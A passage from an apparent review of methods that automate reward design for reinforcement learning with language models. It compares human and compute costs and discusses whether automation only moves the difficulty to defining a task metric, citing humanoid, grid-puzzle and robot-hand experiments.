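| Ma and colleagues | A task description and simulator code with named quantities | Trained up to 400 policies per task |
| Wang and colleagues | A task description, labelled information about the game and a list of common mistakes | Wrote up to four rewards and ran up to 4,500 episodes |
| Müller and Kudenko | A sentence about the goal and, for the kitchen, a rule for ranking pictures | Compared about 5,000 pairs of pictures per training run |
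| Zhao and colleagues | A task description and one successful solution per task | Made up to 3,840 judgements of progress per update |

The human time saved is easiest to estimate for the picture comparisons. The person who judged the simulated backflip spent just under four seconds on each comparison, so 5,000 would take about five and a half hours. The models used instead of a person were small enough to run on one graphics card.

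The search with GPT-4 uses far more computing for each reward it finds. The experts in the Hungry Thirsty study each tried about four rewards, and the search can try a hundred times as many. At fifteen minutes per training run on one graphics card, as for Seo's walking robots, 400 runs would take 100 hours. A person doesn't have to watch the runs, but the method is practical only where a simulator is fast and accurate enough. By contrast, Wang and colleagues estimate that the model calls for their test of three language models cost $9.49.

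### Whether the difficulty moves to the task metric

Automation arguably only moves the difficulty from the shaping reward to the task metric, because a search needs a score to choose between rewards. If the score leaves out something people care about, the search may choose a reward that neglects it, and trying more rewards gives it more chances to find one. The designer then has to define success exactly, which can be as hard as tuning the reward.

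An experiment with a simulated humanoid supports this. Ma and colleagues had a person watch it run and describe what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward using those comments instead of the metric. Twenty people then compared the resulting policy with the one trained with the reward that had scored best on the metric. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, although it ran a little more slowly. Its gait was safer and more stable, qualities to which the metric evidently gave too little weight. The false warnings for HalfCheetah and Hopper also support the point, since the diagnostic rules failed where nobody had defined success.

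Designers needed a task metric even before reward writing was automated. The Hungry Thirsty experts had an exact one, and about half of them still wrote a reward that failed in the hardest layouts. A search that scored each reward in all the layouts could have rejected those rewards. A metric used only to choose between finished policies is also easier to write than a shaped reward, because it doesn't have to guide an untrained agent. For DoorKey, it only has to record whether the agent reached the goal. In tasks like this, automation removes much of the labour without creating an equally hard problem.

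Some tasks remain hard even when success is easy to define. In MultiRoom, one of the grid puzzles, the agent has to get through six rooms, and success is as easy to define as in DoorKey. Yet none of the rewards, generated or written by hand, raised the success rate above 0.5%. The pen-spinning hand also had a clear goal, but people had to divide its training into stages.

These experiments can't show how much work it takes to write a metric, because their benchmarks already had a way to measure performance. Outside a simulator, that work can be considerable, as Lee and colleagues found when they had to define a stack of two objects. For laundry, Amin and colleagues relied on people's judgement instead.
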